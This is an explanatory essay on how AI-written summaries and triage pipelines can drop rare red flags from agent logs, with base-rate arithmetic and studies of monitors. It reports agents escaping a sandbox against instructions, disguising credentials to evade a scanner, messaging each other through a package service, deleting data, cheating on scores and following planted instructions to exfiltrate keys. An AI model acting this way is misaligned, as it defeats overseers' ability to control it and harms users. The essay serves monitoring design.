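# The risk that model summaries hide rare anomalies from human overseers

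## How overseers come to read summaries instead of logs

Computer systems keep records of what they do. A web server writes a line for every request, and a bedside monitor stores a patient's heart rhythm. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running code, browsing the web or operating other software, leaves a step-by-step record of its instructions and actions, often with its reasoning. The raw log is the full record before any summarizing or filtering. An AI agent's raw log is also called a transcript. Increasingly, the people who oversee these systems read a language model's summary, the results of a search, or a ranked list of alerts instead of the raw log.

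Summaries save overseers a lot of reading, but they can leave out red flags, which are events in a log that overseers would want to know about, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A red flag may take up only one line among many thousands. If the summary omits that line, the overseer reads a fluent account of an ordinary session, with no sign that anything is missing. Looking for anomalies, or events unlike the rest of the log, only partly helps, because a strange command may be harmless and an agent may send customer data to the wrong place with an ordinary one.

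### Volume, length and privacy

Having too many records to read is an old problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (August 2000), Axelsson estimated that a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users could produce about a million audit records a day. AI companies now face similar numbers with much longer records. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding agent runs inside the company in five months. Spending one minute on each of a million runs would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a month's work for a hundred people.

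*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes single exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's language model, that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and include screenshots. At that length, even a model can review only one exchange at a time, because a second would not fit in its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once.

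Privacy concerns would keep people from reading most logs even if they had time. Sumers and colleagues give privacy and scale as two reasons against having staff read traffic that no classifier has flagged. Some customers want even less human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a scheme in which Anthropic's business customers can keep logs in their own storage, hold the encryption keys and opt for fully automated review. Anthropic puts its summaries under the same access controls as the original text, so summaries protect privacy only because staff open fewer logs, and any overlooked red flag would be in the logs they don't open.

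### From an event to a decision

Suppose an agent, asked to repair a program on a company server, copies a file of passwords to an outside address. Before anyone can respond, the system must log the copying, and monitoring must cover that log. A model then summarizes the log, or a search retrieves passages from it, and the summary or passages must include the copying. A model or a fixed rule must flag the case for human review. Someone must read the flagged material, recognize what happened, and escalate the case to people who can act on it, for instance by suspending an account or stopping the agent.

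Real pipelines rearrange the middle of this sequence. Some flag first and summarize only what they have flagged, and some do both in one pass. The early steps are easy to forget because a test of a monitor usually starts by giving it a log. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, treats coverage and capability as separate claims for a developer to establish. Coverage means that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its agents internally. Capability means that the monitors would detect an agent that went rogue in one of those settings. However capable the monitors are, they can't detect an agent in a setting where none of them run.

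We can measure the losses at each step using recall, the share of red flags that the step passes on. A miss is a red flag that the step doesn't pass on, so recall equals one minus the miss rate. A false alarm is a harmless case that the step flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that contain a red flag. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that contain a red flag before any sorting.

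Small losses at each step compound. End-to-end recall is the share of real red flags that survive every step and lead a person to act. If each of the six steps (logging, coverage, summary or search, flagging, reading, escalation) passes on 95% of the red flags that reach it, end-to-end recall is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%, so about a quarter of the red flags are lost.

### Twenty red flags in a million sessions

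Suppose a company's agents run one million sessions a month, and 20 of them, or one in 50,000, contain a red flag. An automated triage step selects the sessions that a person will examine, and the company closes the rest unexamined. If the step has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it selects 18 of the 20 sessions with a red flag, along with about 10,000 sessions without one. The company closes the other two red-flag sessions unexamined.

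| | Sent to readers | Closed unread | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a red flag | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 989,980 | 999,980 |
| Total | about 10,018 | about 989,982 | 1,000,000 |

Triage sends readers about 10,000 sessions a month, of which 18 contain a red flag. That is a precision of about 0.18%, or one session in every 557. A session from this pile is still about 90 times as likely to contain a red flag as one drawn from the whole month. But at ten minutes a session, reading the pile takes about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for about ten people, and each of them would find fewer than two red flags in the month.

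The argument behind this table comes from Axelsson, who made it about intrusion detection systems, software that watches computers and networks for break-ins. He begins with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who correctly do. Most people guess a much higher chance, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

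Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, 1 − b is nearly 1, and the result depends mostly on how f compares with b. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten of the million audit records, which gives the same base rate of 20 in a million. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of his alarms are real. Lowering detection to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system much more than its ability to recognize an intrusion does.

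The same holds for the agent sessions. Perfect recall would raise precision from 0.18% to 0.20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 1.8%, and cutting it to 0.001% would raise precision to 64%, with ten false alarms a month. But recall and the false-alarm rate usually rise and fall together. A shortage of readers can therefore lead to missed red flags, because a designer who makes a detector stricter to spare the readers will normally lose some real cases too.

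Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships. He judged that if half of all alarms were false, most operators would have lost faith in the device. That is an extrapolation from other trades, but 99.8% of alarms are false in the running example, so the concern would remain even if his estimate were far off. Most of the detectors he reviewed fell well short of his requirements, and several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those products are no longer in use, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something equally rare.

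A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, takes the low base rate as given. Acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the system pointless, so the paper analyzes waiting-time policies, which are rules for when and how to respond.

About 99.9998% of the sessions that the company closes unread are harmless. Axelsson calculated the equivalent figure for his own case and saw no cause for concern, since a silent alarm nearly always means that nothing happened. But the figure is nearly useless to an overseer who cares about the two missed sessions, because a triage step that flagged nothing would still score 99.998%.

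### Anthropic's hierarchical summarization

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The company already had classifiers, models trained to score each exchange for particular kinds of harm, but Sumers and colleagues give two reasons these were not enough. First, a request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, an operation that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks innocent by itself, and scoring clicks separately loses the information needed to see the pattern. Second, classifiers look for harms their makers had in mind, and Anthropic could not be sure which harms a new product would bring. In February 2025 the team published a design, which it described as early research, that adds summaries on top of the classifiers.

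A model first summarizes each exchange, including everything the user supplied and everything Claude did in return, in a few hundred tokens. For the longest exchanges, the summary is about a thousandth of the original length. It has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt secret so that users cannot easily write text to distort the summary.

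Hundreds of these short summaries fit into one context window, so a model reads a batch of them, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary with a breakdown of what the user has been doing, an analysis of possible harms, and citations to representative interactions. The citations let a human reviewer trace a general statement about an account to the exchanges behind it.

Because a summary alone doesn't show which accounts need review, Anthropic's team added a description of harm tiers to the prompt, with examples of behavior for each tier. The model assigns a tier as it summarizes, and the tier determines what goes to human review. A reviewer on the Safeguards team, which enforces Anthropic's usage rules, reads the usage summary first. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other exchanges.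 Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes milder measures, such as adding instructions in real time to steer the model's answer.

Grouping sessions by user raises the base rate of red flags. Suppose the million sessions in the running example come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and the 20 red flags fall in 20 different accounts. One account in 2,500 then contains a red flag. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, readers would receive about 518 accounts, 18 of which contain a red flag, and precision would rise to about 3.5%. But those accounts hold about 10,360 sessions, slightly more than readers would receive without grouping. Readers save time only if they can rely on the usage summaries and citations to find the right session.

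Overseers who read summaries instead of logs depend on the first summary of each interaction. Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared such summaries with the original exchanges, which came from real use and from internal red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. They rated each summary for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it captured everything important) on a scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No". "Mostly" allowed for minor deficiencies, and the team considered it good enough for judging harm. Of the summaries written by an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% scored "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% did for completeness.

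These are good results for compression on this scale, and they are evidence that a reviewer will rarely be misled about the purpose of an ordinary session. But the team that runs the system produced them, and Sumers and colleagues give no separate score for the harmful exchanges in the sample. An average quality score is weak evidence about rare events because, if 2% of summaries had serious gaps, a month of a million sessions would produce 20,000 such summaries, and those gaps could include all 20 red flags.

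Usage summaries were harder to check because they contain broader inferences about a person's behavior. Sumers and colleagues validated them as they worked. Reviewers read each summary, went to the exchanges if it looked suspicious, and formed a judgment. The team found the summaries highly reliable as indicators of usage patterns, and tuned the prompt by measuring precision and recall against the reviewers' judgments. The precision measurement is sound, since reviewers had read the raw exchanges before confirming a violation. The recall measurement is more doubtful. If the first summary left out a red flag, the usage summary would look clean, and the reviewer would have no reason to open the log. The case would then be counted as a correct decision to leave the account alone.

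### Harms that nobody listed

Apart from saving time, the strongest reason to summarize is that a summary can preserve evidence of harms that no classifier was trained on. A spam classifier gives a low score to an attempt to buy bomb ingredients, and that score contains no information about the attempt. A written summary may still mention the purchase, and a model or person who reads it later can recognize the danger. Anthropic's team told the summarizing model to flag overtly harmful use even when the list of harms did not describe it. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list had not explicitly covered.

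Axelsson had noted the opposite result for the older kind of detector, which matched activity against descriptions of known attacks. In tests for DARPA, the US defense research agency, these detectors did much worse on new attacks. A language model has general knowledge, so it seems reasonable to expect it to do better here. But the published evidence is a single easy example, since almost anybody would see that buying explosives is alarming. It includes no count of the unlisted harms that the summaries left out.

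Anthropic's team also reported that, apart from the activity of known red-teamers, the most harmful behavior the monitoring found in the early period was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That may well be an accurate picture of how people were using a new and clumsy product, but a system that missed rarer and worse behavior would have produced the same report.

Anthropic runs a companion system that looks for the unexpected across many users at once. *Clio* (2024) reports an analysis of one million Claude.ai conversations, in which the system summarized conversations and grouped similar ones. The company uses it to find coordinated abuse and to watch for "unknown unknowns" during product launches and major world events. Clustering suits behavior that many people share. A red flag that occurs in a single session gives the system little to group, so the closer look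 at individual accounts is more likely to find it.

### Later practice

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the use of language models to monitor agents as common. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. monika_j and Hobbhahn call AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and add that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. Anthropic still uses hierarchical summarization as one of its tools for continuous monitoring, according to *Safeguarding Claude*, C# Corner's outside account of the company's safeguards.

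OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain, with four automated layers before any human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. A model-based reviewer comes next, then an investigative agent, then an automated investigation. Running the checks that need the least compute first is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem, because each layer can remove false alarms that the previous one let through. But a later layer cannot recover a red flag that an earlier one dismissed, unless something else brings the case back.

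OpenAI also looks for failures it did not specify in advance. In a post on its alignment blog, it describes having reasoning models read real conversations for signs, sometimes subtle, that the user was not well served, and then diagnose what went wrong. This method depends on the user's reactions, so the models would have much less evidence when an agent works alone overnight or successfully deceives its user.

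Few cases reached people at an earlier stage of OpenAI's monitoring. Over the five months that IT Brief UK reported on, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to safety and security staff, and many of those conversations came from deliberate red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming. A thousand alerts among tens of millions of trajectories is at most about one in 10,000. At that rate, the company in the running example would have to read about 100 sessions a month, compared with the 10,000 it gets from the triage step with the 1% false-alarm rate.

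A monitor can therefore keep the workload small, but it is harder to tell from the outside whether it misses red flags. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. OpenAI had one check for missed incidents. Its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, and it also found incidents they had not reported. This is evidence of recall for the kind of incident that employees notice, but the check cannot detect red flags that both the employees and the monitor missed.

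## Listing the red flags and checking raw logs for them by rule

OpenAI could compare its monitor with employees' reports because the employees had already picked out events that mattered. Overseers without such reports need a written list of the events that must be reported to them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a summary left out something important, and the people building the pipeline don't know what to test.

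The list has to cover three kinds of red flag. A fixed rule can find some, such as a command that deletes a database, in the raw log. Others take judgment, so the list describes them in words and a model checks whether a session fits the description. The rest are events that nobody foresaw, and for these the list can only name places to look and people to tell.

### What an entry contains

A usable entry gives the event, the evidence that would show it happened, its severity and the person who must see it. For a coding agent, one entry of each kind might look like this:

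| | Found by a rule | Judged by a model | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes a live database, or files outside its workspace | The agent does something its user ruled out, or gets around a block | Activity that the task doesn't explain |
| Evidence | The command, the file path, the program responsible and the time | The user's instruction and the conflicting action, both quoted from the log | An odd alert, cost or burst of traffic, matched to the sessions running at the time |
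| Severity | Catastrophic for live data, otherwise critical | Critical | Critical until someone explains it |
| Who must see it | An on-call engineer who can stop the agent, and the owner of the data | A reviewer who can open the whole transcript | An investigator with access to the raw logs of several systems |

The severity labels come from a US military safety standard, which *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted to AI agents. Each level requires a different response. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing and goes to a person immediately, while a critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff check marginal failures by periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones.

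Boston and colleagues tried this on 220 runs of an early-stage system for auditing financial documents, using synthetic data. Fixed routing rules sent all 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking, which cut the number of findings people had to read 43-fold. But the rules could only route what the monitors flagged, and the monitors could not tell runs with errors planted in the documents from clean runs, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the errors.

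The last row of the table matters as much as the others. A cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, 2026, weeks before the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends linking every flag to a responsible owner and to the work that escalation pauses, so that someone has the duty and the means to respond.

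Different people can write different entries on the list of red flags. The owner of a database can say which deletions are forbidden, and safety staff can write the descriptions that a model applies. No outside standard defines what the list must include for AI agents, so a developer that writes its own list also decides what counts as a miss. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents turned a wiki site into a message board for tips on cheating in evaluations, the company argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behavior.

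Past incidents are a sensible starting point for a list of red flags. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) presents a taxonomy of coding agents' safety failures, built from problem reports on GitHub, the code-sharing site. One researcher labeled 118 reports to develop the first version, and three annotators then labeled the rest, adding new categories as needed. They scored severity on a five-point scale that reflected both the damage and the work of repairing it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published model reports. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch, so a list drawn only from known incidents could miss these too.

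### Rules for actions and rules for words

In July 2026 several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorization, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A rule can catch this by checking whether a deletion touched anything outside the folder where the agent was supposed to work. The check doesn't depend on what the agent intended. Network security teams have long used similar rules.

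A rule can only catch events recorded in the log it checks. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. In its example, a coding agent follows a planted instruction to run a script, which uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then does the work the task called for. The agent's transcript shows one command that finished successfully, so even a faithful summary of it can't reveal the theft. The system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting to the server. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for detecting cheating in agent evaluations, also collects evidence from the surrounding infrastructure, because transcripts omit some of an agent's effects on the host machine.

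Bühler and colleagues use four classes of rule, which cover reading credentials, changing or deleting files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting untrusted network addresses. Each rule tests one system call at a time. An alert includes the rule and the details a person needs to judge the alert, such as the name and command line of the program that opened a private key. If a task needs an outside resource, the operator adds it to an allow list for that task.

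The team tested the rules on five types of attack, running each one five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 50 runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18 and raised no alert in the other 32. This is a good result for such simple rules, but 32 runs are too few to rule out the base-rate problem, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, the running example of a million sessions a month would produce about 90,000 false alarms a month.

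All four misses involved the same attack, which added an attacker's address to the project's settings as a place to send code. The agent made the change inside its permitted workspace and never sent anything, so no rule applied. A rule that flags new addresses would catch the attack, but some normal tasks also involve adding an address. Action rules typically fail this way. They reliably catch the actions they were written to forbid, but they miss harmful actions that are permitted and look like ordinary work.

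Rules that search for words are usually weaker. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from government AI institutes, METR and elsewhere, describes a search of agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused a task. The search found a few cases, but the researchers then read transcripts and found clear refusals that used none of those words. An example search in UK AISI's documentation looks for "password", "secret" and "token". It would match a lot of harmless programming work and miss an agent that copied a credentials file without mentioning any of the three.

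An agent can also evade a pattern deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that disguised a login credential so that a credential scanner no longer recognized it. False alarms can be as bad as missed anomalies. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of how coding agents respect boundaries, a blind human review rejected all 31 raw findings of an automatic checker. Someone should read a sample of a rule's hits before the rule is used.

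### Reporting the result of a check

Once a rule has passed that test, its alerts should go to readers unsummarized. An alert with the rule, the program, the file and the time is already short, and a reader can quickly compare it with the log. A summary might omit the event or soften it, for instance by describing a deleted database as cleanup. Bühler and colleagues also point out that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads the transcript. A rule on system calls doesn't process that text. Readers can still use a summary alongside the alert to learn what the agent was working on.

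People can read the hits directly only while there are few of them, and when the event is rare, most hits may be false alarms. If a rule produces too many hits, its owner can narrow it, extend the allow list, or group identical hits under one heading with a count. Having a model summarize the hits would also leave less to read, but it would bring back the risk that a summary hides a real anomaly.

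Each check should report one of three results for each session: found, not found or not run. If a report leaves out checks that found nothing, a reader can't tell a clean log from one that the checker failed to open. In the running example, if a check crashed on the longest 2% of sessions, 20,000 unchecked sessions a month would look clean, and long sessions give an agent more opportunities to do something wrong.

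Software for checking computers against security rules already makes this distinction. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specified XCCDF, a standard format for security checklists and their results. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* describes a scanner that uses this format and reports "error", "not checked" and "unknown" separately from "pass" and "fail". Tools for AI logs can do the same. Meridian Labs' *Results*, part of the documentation for the log-analysis tool Inspect Scout, lists separate fields for the value a scan returned, any error, and whether the job covered all the transcripts. These fields help an overseer only if the final report includes them. The report should also identify the log that was checked, because "no keys uploaded" means much less if the check covered only the agent's transcript.

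### Red flags that need judgment

OpenAI told one of its long-running models to post the results of a programming contest entry only to Slack, though the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the entry on GitHub. A rule that flags every connection to GitHub would also flag the many coding agents that use the site routinely. This connection was a red flag because the user had earlier said to post only to Slack, and a rule that tests one action at a time can't detect this because it doesn't check earlier instructions.

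The entry therefore needs a description that a model can apply to a whole session. Dubois and colleagues advise defining each category in detail, with examples of what fits and what doesn't. For the GitHub case, the definition might cover any action that conflicts with an explicit instruction, or any attempt to get past a block. An agent that hits a block, stops and tells the user would be a good example of what doesn't fit. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category, so that the model can report anything the definitions miss.

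Models sometimes flag things that aren't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making the model cite the relevant passage, which lets a reviewer catch false alarms. Citations don't help with red flags the model missed, so they also recommend reading a sample of the sessions it did not flag. When an organization replaces the monitoring model, it has to repeat the validation, because a different model may apply the same definitions differently.

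### A direct comparison of rules and models

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, compared rules and model monitors on the same sessions. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as an agent that had to match four orders with their delivery records and submit a report. It could see its score, the share of orders in the report that it had marked complete. The two known ways to cheat were to drop an unfinished order from the report and to mark an order complete without citing any delivery evidence. The agent could also get an undeserved high score through an honest mistake, such as entering a wrong quantity, so a monitor that treated every inflated score as cheating would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

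To label the sessions, Kezendirane replayed each one in a fresh simulator and checked whether the agent had used either trick. He then undid the trick in the final state and recalculated the score, to see whether cheating had raised it. The 60 sessions contained 14 exploit attempts, 12 of which succeeded, along with 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. He excluded the other two sessions because they fitted none of these groups.

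The model monitors received the full log and a computed list of what each action had changed. One prompt defined manipulation as only the two known tricks, while the other defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught, of 14 | False alarms, of 35 honest failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect (primary test) | 9 | 1 |
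| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two tricks only | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, defined by effect | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two tricks only | 13 | 20 |

Changing the prompt moved the Llama monitor from missing most exploits to flagging more than half of the honest failures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the stronger model, was much better at distinguishing exploits from honest failures. In its primary test, it rated an exploit attempt as more suspicious than an honest failure with an inflated score about 80% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 66% to 93%, because there were so few exploits. Extra evidence did not help Gemini. With the log alone and the effect-based prompt, it caught 11 exploits and raised three false alarms.

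The rules had perfect recall partly because they define the two tricks the same way the labels do. This result shows that a rule works very well when someone can state exactly what to look for and the log records it. The rules also raised one false alarm in 44 honest sessions, or about 2.3%. At that rate, the running example would produce about 23,000 false alarms a month, though a single case is far too little data to estimate the rate.

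Kezendirane also scripted sessions with another exploit, which inflated the score through work outside the task. Neither the rules nor any of the prompts mentioned this exploit, and the rules missed it every time. Gemini flagged none of the first five sessions and none of the 25 in a preregistered replication. Still, 16 of its 20 explanations in the first set described the extra work accurately, and a keyword check found the work mentioned in 82 of 100 in the replication. Gemini treated these sessions as incomplete tasks, even when the prompt told it to judge actions by their effect on the score.

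A summary can therefore mention an event without showing why it matters. A summary that mentioned the extra work would score well on completeness, the measure Anthropic's team used for its own summaries. But an overseer who opens only flagged sessions would never read it, and one who did read it would see the action described as part of an ordinary failure. The argument that summaries preserve evidence of harms nobody listed may well be right, but someone still has to recognize what that evidence means.

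By contrast, the smaller Llama monitor, given the log alone and the prompt that named only the two known tricks, flagged all 25 sessions in the replication and none of 25 similar-looking honest ones. But every explanation it gave was that the agent had removed required orders, which had not happened. Such a monitor could be useful as an alarm, but a reviewer who checked its explanation against the log would find it false and might dismiss a real exploit.

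These results come from one artificial task and small agents. The Llama agent completed only two of ten tasks in a version without pressure to cheat. The unfamiliar exploit came from a single script, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning. A stronger monitor with more reasoning might have made the connection. Kezendirane tried to get more data from a second agent, but it made only four exploit attempts in 300 sessions, too few for a useful comparison.

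### Red flags that nobody foresaw

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an AI agent called ROME, reports that the first warning of a problem came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the team's own monitoring. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. When the violations recurred, the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with sessions in which the agent was running code. The agent had started the activity itself, although no task called for it.

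The firewall had no rules specific to AI agents, but it enforced a general boundary, and the team then used the raw logs to trace the cause. A list of red flags can cover unforeseen events in the same way, with an entry that names some independent signals, such as network alerts and computing bills, and authorizes one person to investigate them in the raw logs. That person has to decide whether the event was a red flag, because what happened becomes clear only during the investigation.

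General boundaries don't catch activity that uses a permitted route. In the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its agents an internal service for downloading software packages, and the agents unexpectedly began using it to send each other messages. A rule that allowed connections to that service would have let the messages through.

Users' reactions are another signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the code deleted entire rows. The user's annoyed reply revealed the problem. This signal helps find common faults, but if the same factor applied to the running example, it would only raise the rate from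 one in 50,000 to one in 25,000.

Reading raw transcripts at random has a similar limit, since a sample of 500 sessions from the million would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 20 red flags. Dubois and colleagues suggest also reading transcripts that look odd, such as successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. Readers who do this may notice something that no description covers, but they will miss a red flag in a session whose length and result are ordinary.

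Once someone has explained an unforeseen event, people can write a rule or description for it. OpenAI built new evaluations and a monitor for whole sessions after its long-running model behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity, but in one of them the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, which another company might have rated as more severe.

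## Choosing how the summary is made and who writes it

Rules and descriptions can pick out particular events, but a reader also needs to know what the agent was doing, and for most sessions will learn this from a summary. The people who build the pipeline decide what the summarizing model receives, how much it may write, whether it writes prose or fills in a list, and whether the agent that did the work may write the summary itself. All of these choices affect how often summaries omit red flags.

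### How a rare event drops out

Suppose the agent that copied a password file to an outside address while repairing a program took 400 actions in that session, and the summary is limited to 300 words. At 15 words per action, the summary has room for 20 actions, or 5% of the session. The model has to merge or skip the rest, and it may leave out the copying command to make room for the diagnosis, the repair and the tests, which are what the user asked about. If the limit stays the same as sessions get longer, the summary can cover an even smaller share of the actions.

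Models may also write too little when they have room for more. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared model and expert summaries of court cases. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, while every proprietary model except GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800.

Besides fitting the space, the model has to select the important material, and it does this less well when that material is sparse. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) studied 1,049 legal opinions in which annotators had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions. The marked passages made up 7.66% of the opinions but 66.51% of the human-written summaries. The best of eight small open-weight models covered 72.5% of the key facts in those passages, compared with 98.2% for the human summaries. In 40 computer graphics papers, where arguments filled about three-quarters of the text, the best model covered 80.6%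 and the human summaries 81.3%. Legal opinions and computer graphics papers differ in other ways, so sparsity may not explain the whole contrast. An anomaly that takes up one line among thousands is far sparser than the marked passages in the legal opinions.

Models also lose information when the input is long. They tend to use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle, and Elaraby and Litman found that this bias reduced the coverage of legal arguments. Models that monitor agents similarly miss dangerous actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones.

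Some warning signs are visible only when several numbers are combined. A log may record a heart rate every few minutes, but no single line shows that it stayed high for an hour. Similarly, a series of small downloads may add up to the whole customer database. A model has to do the arithmetic to report such a result, and it may not do it.

Systems that summarize many sessions at once can lose an event even after the model has read it. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a method that groups similar texts and has a model write one short text to represent each group. In one version, the model sees only ten randomly chosen members of the group. For a set of banking questions, the prompt asks for a single question that represents the group concisely. If a group of 1,000 sessions contains one red flag, a random sample of ten has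 a 1% chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, a model that followed the instruction well would describe the other nine sessions.

Diaz-Rodriguez also proposes a way of sampling that favors texts unlike one another, which should pick up odd-looking sessions more often but wouldn't help with a red flag that looks like ordinary work. The method is meant for sorting texts by topic, where it helps that language models filter out "secondary or noisy content", but an overseer may be looking for that content.

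### Omissions in long legal cases

Court cases are a reasonable stand-in for agent logs, because a case can include dozens of documents and an important fact may appear in only one of them. Dou and colleagues took 100 US civil rights cases, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts had already summarized the cases, spending one to four hours on each, and twelve models then summarized them too. An automatic grader extracted 26 kinds of information from every summary, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement, and compared the models' entries with the experts'.

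In this test, recall is the share of the experts' facts that the model's summary also contains, and precision is the share of the model's facts that match the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. It left out nearly half of the facts the experts included, although its prompt defined all 26 items. The third of its facts that didn't match the experts' may include true ones that the experts chose to leave out. Ten of the twelve models had a precision at least ten points above their recall.

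The misses were concentrated in rare items. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.97 for filing dates and 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three kinds of settlement detail. The five best models all scored below 0.2 on settlements, related cases and court monitoring of an agreement. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these scores rest on little data. Settlement terms also tend to come near the end of the documents and to have several parts, while the parties' names recur throughout, so the test can't separate the effect of rarity from those of position and complexity. Some models missed details because the researchers cut text from the end of each document when a case was too long for the model. Gemini could take in a million tokens, so these cuts don't explain its misses on settlements.

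Scores also fell as cases got longer, even for models whose context windows could easily hold the whole case. On an overall score out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 lost between 4 and 11 points from the shortest cases to the longest. GPT-5 started lower than the others but did not decline.

The checklist was incomplete. In 78% of cases, the expert's summary contained facts that fitted none of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary. People who knew the field had designed the list, but it still missed things that other experts thought a reader should know. The models seldom chose the same extra facts as the experts. GPT-4.1 did best, with a score of 17.3 out of 100. A list of red flags for agents will have gaps too, and this result suggests that asking the model for anything else important will fill only a few of them.

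### Newer models on incident logs

The models in that test date from 2025, and later ones have improved. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested models released up to early 2026 on computer logs averaging 56,000 lines. The logs were synthetic, but each was based on a company's published report of a system failure. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run Python code to analyze the log. It then had to describe the system, go through the incident phase by phase, and give a diagnosis with evidence. Two model judges compared its answer with a reference summary.

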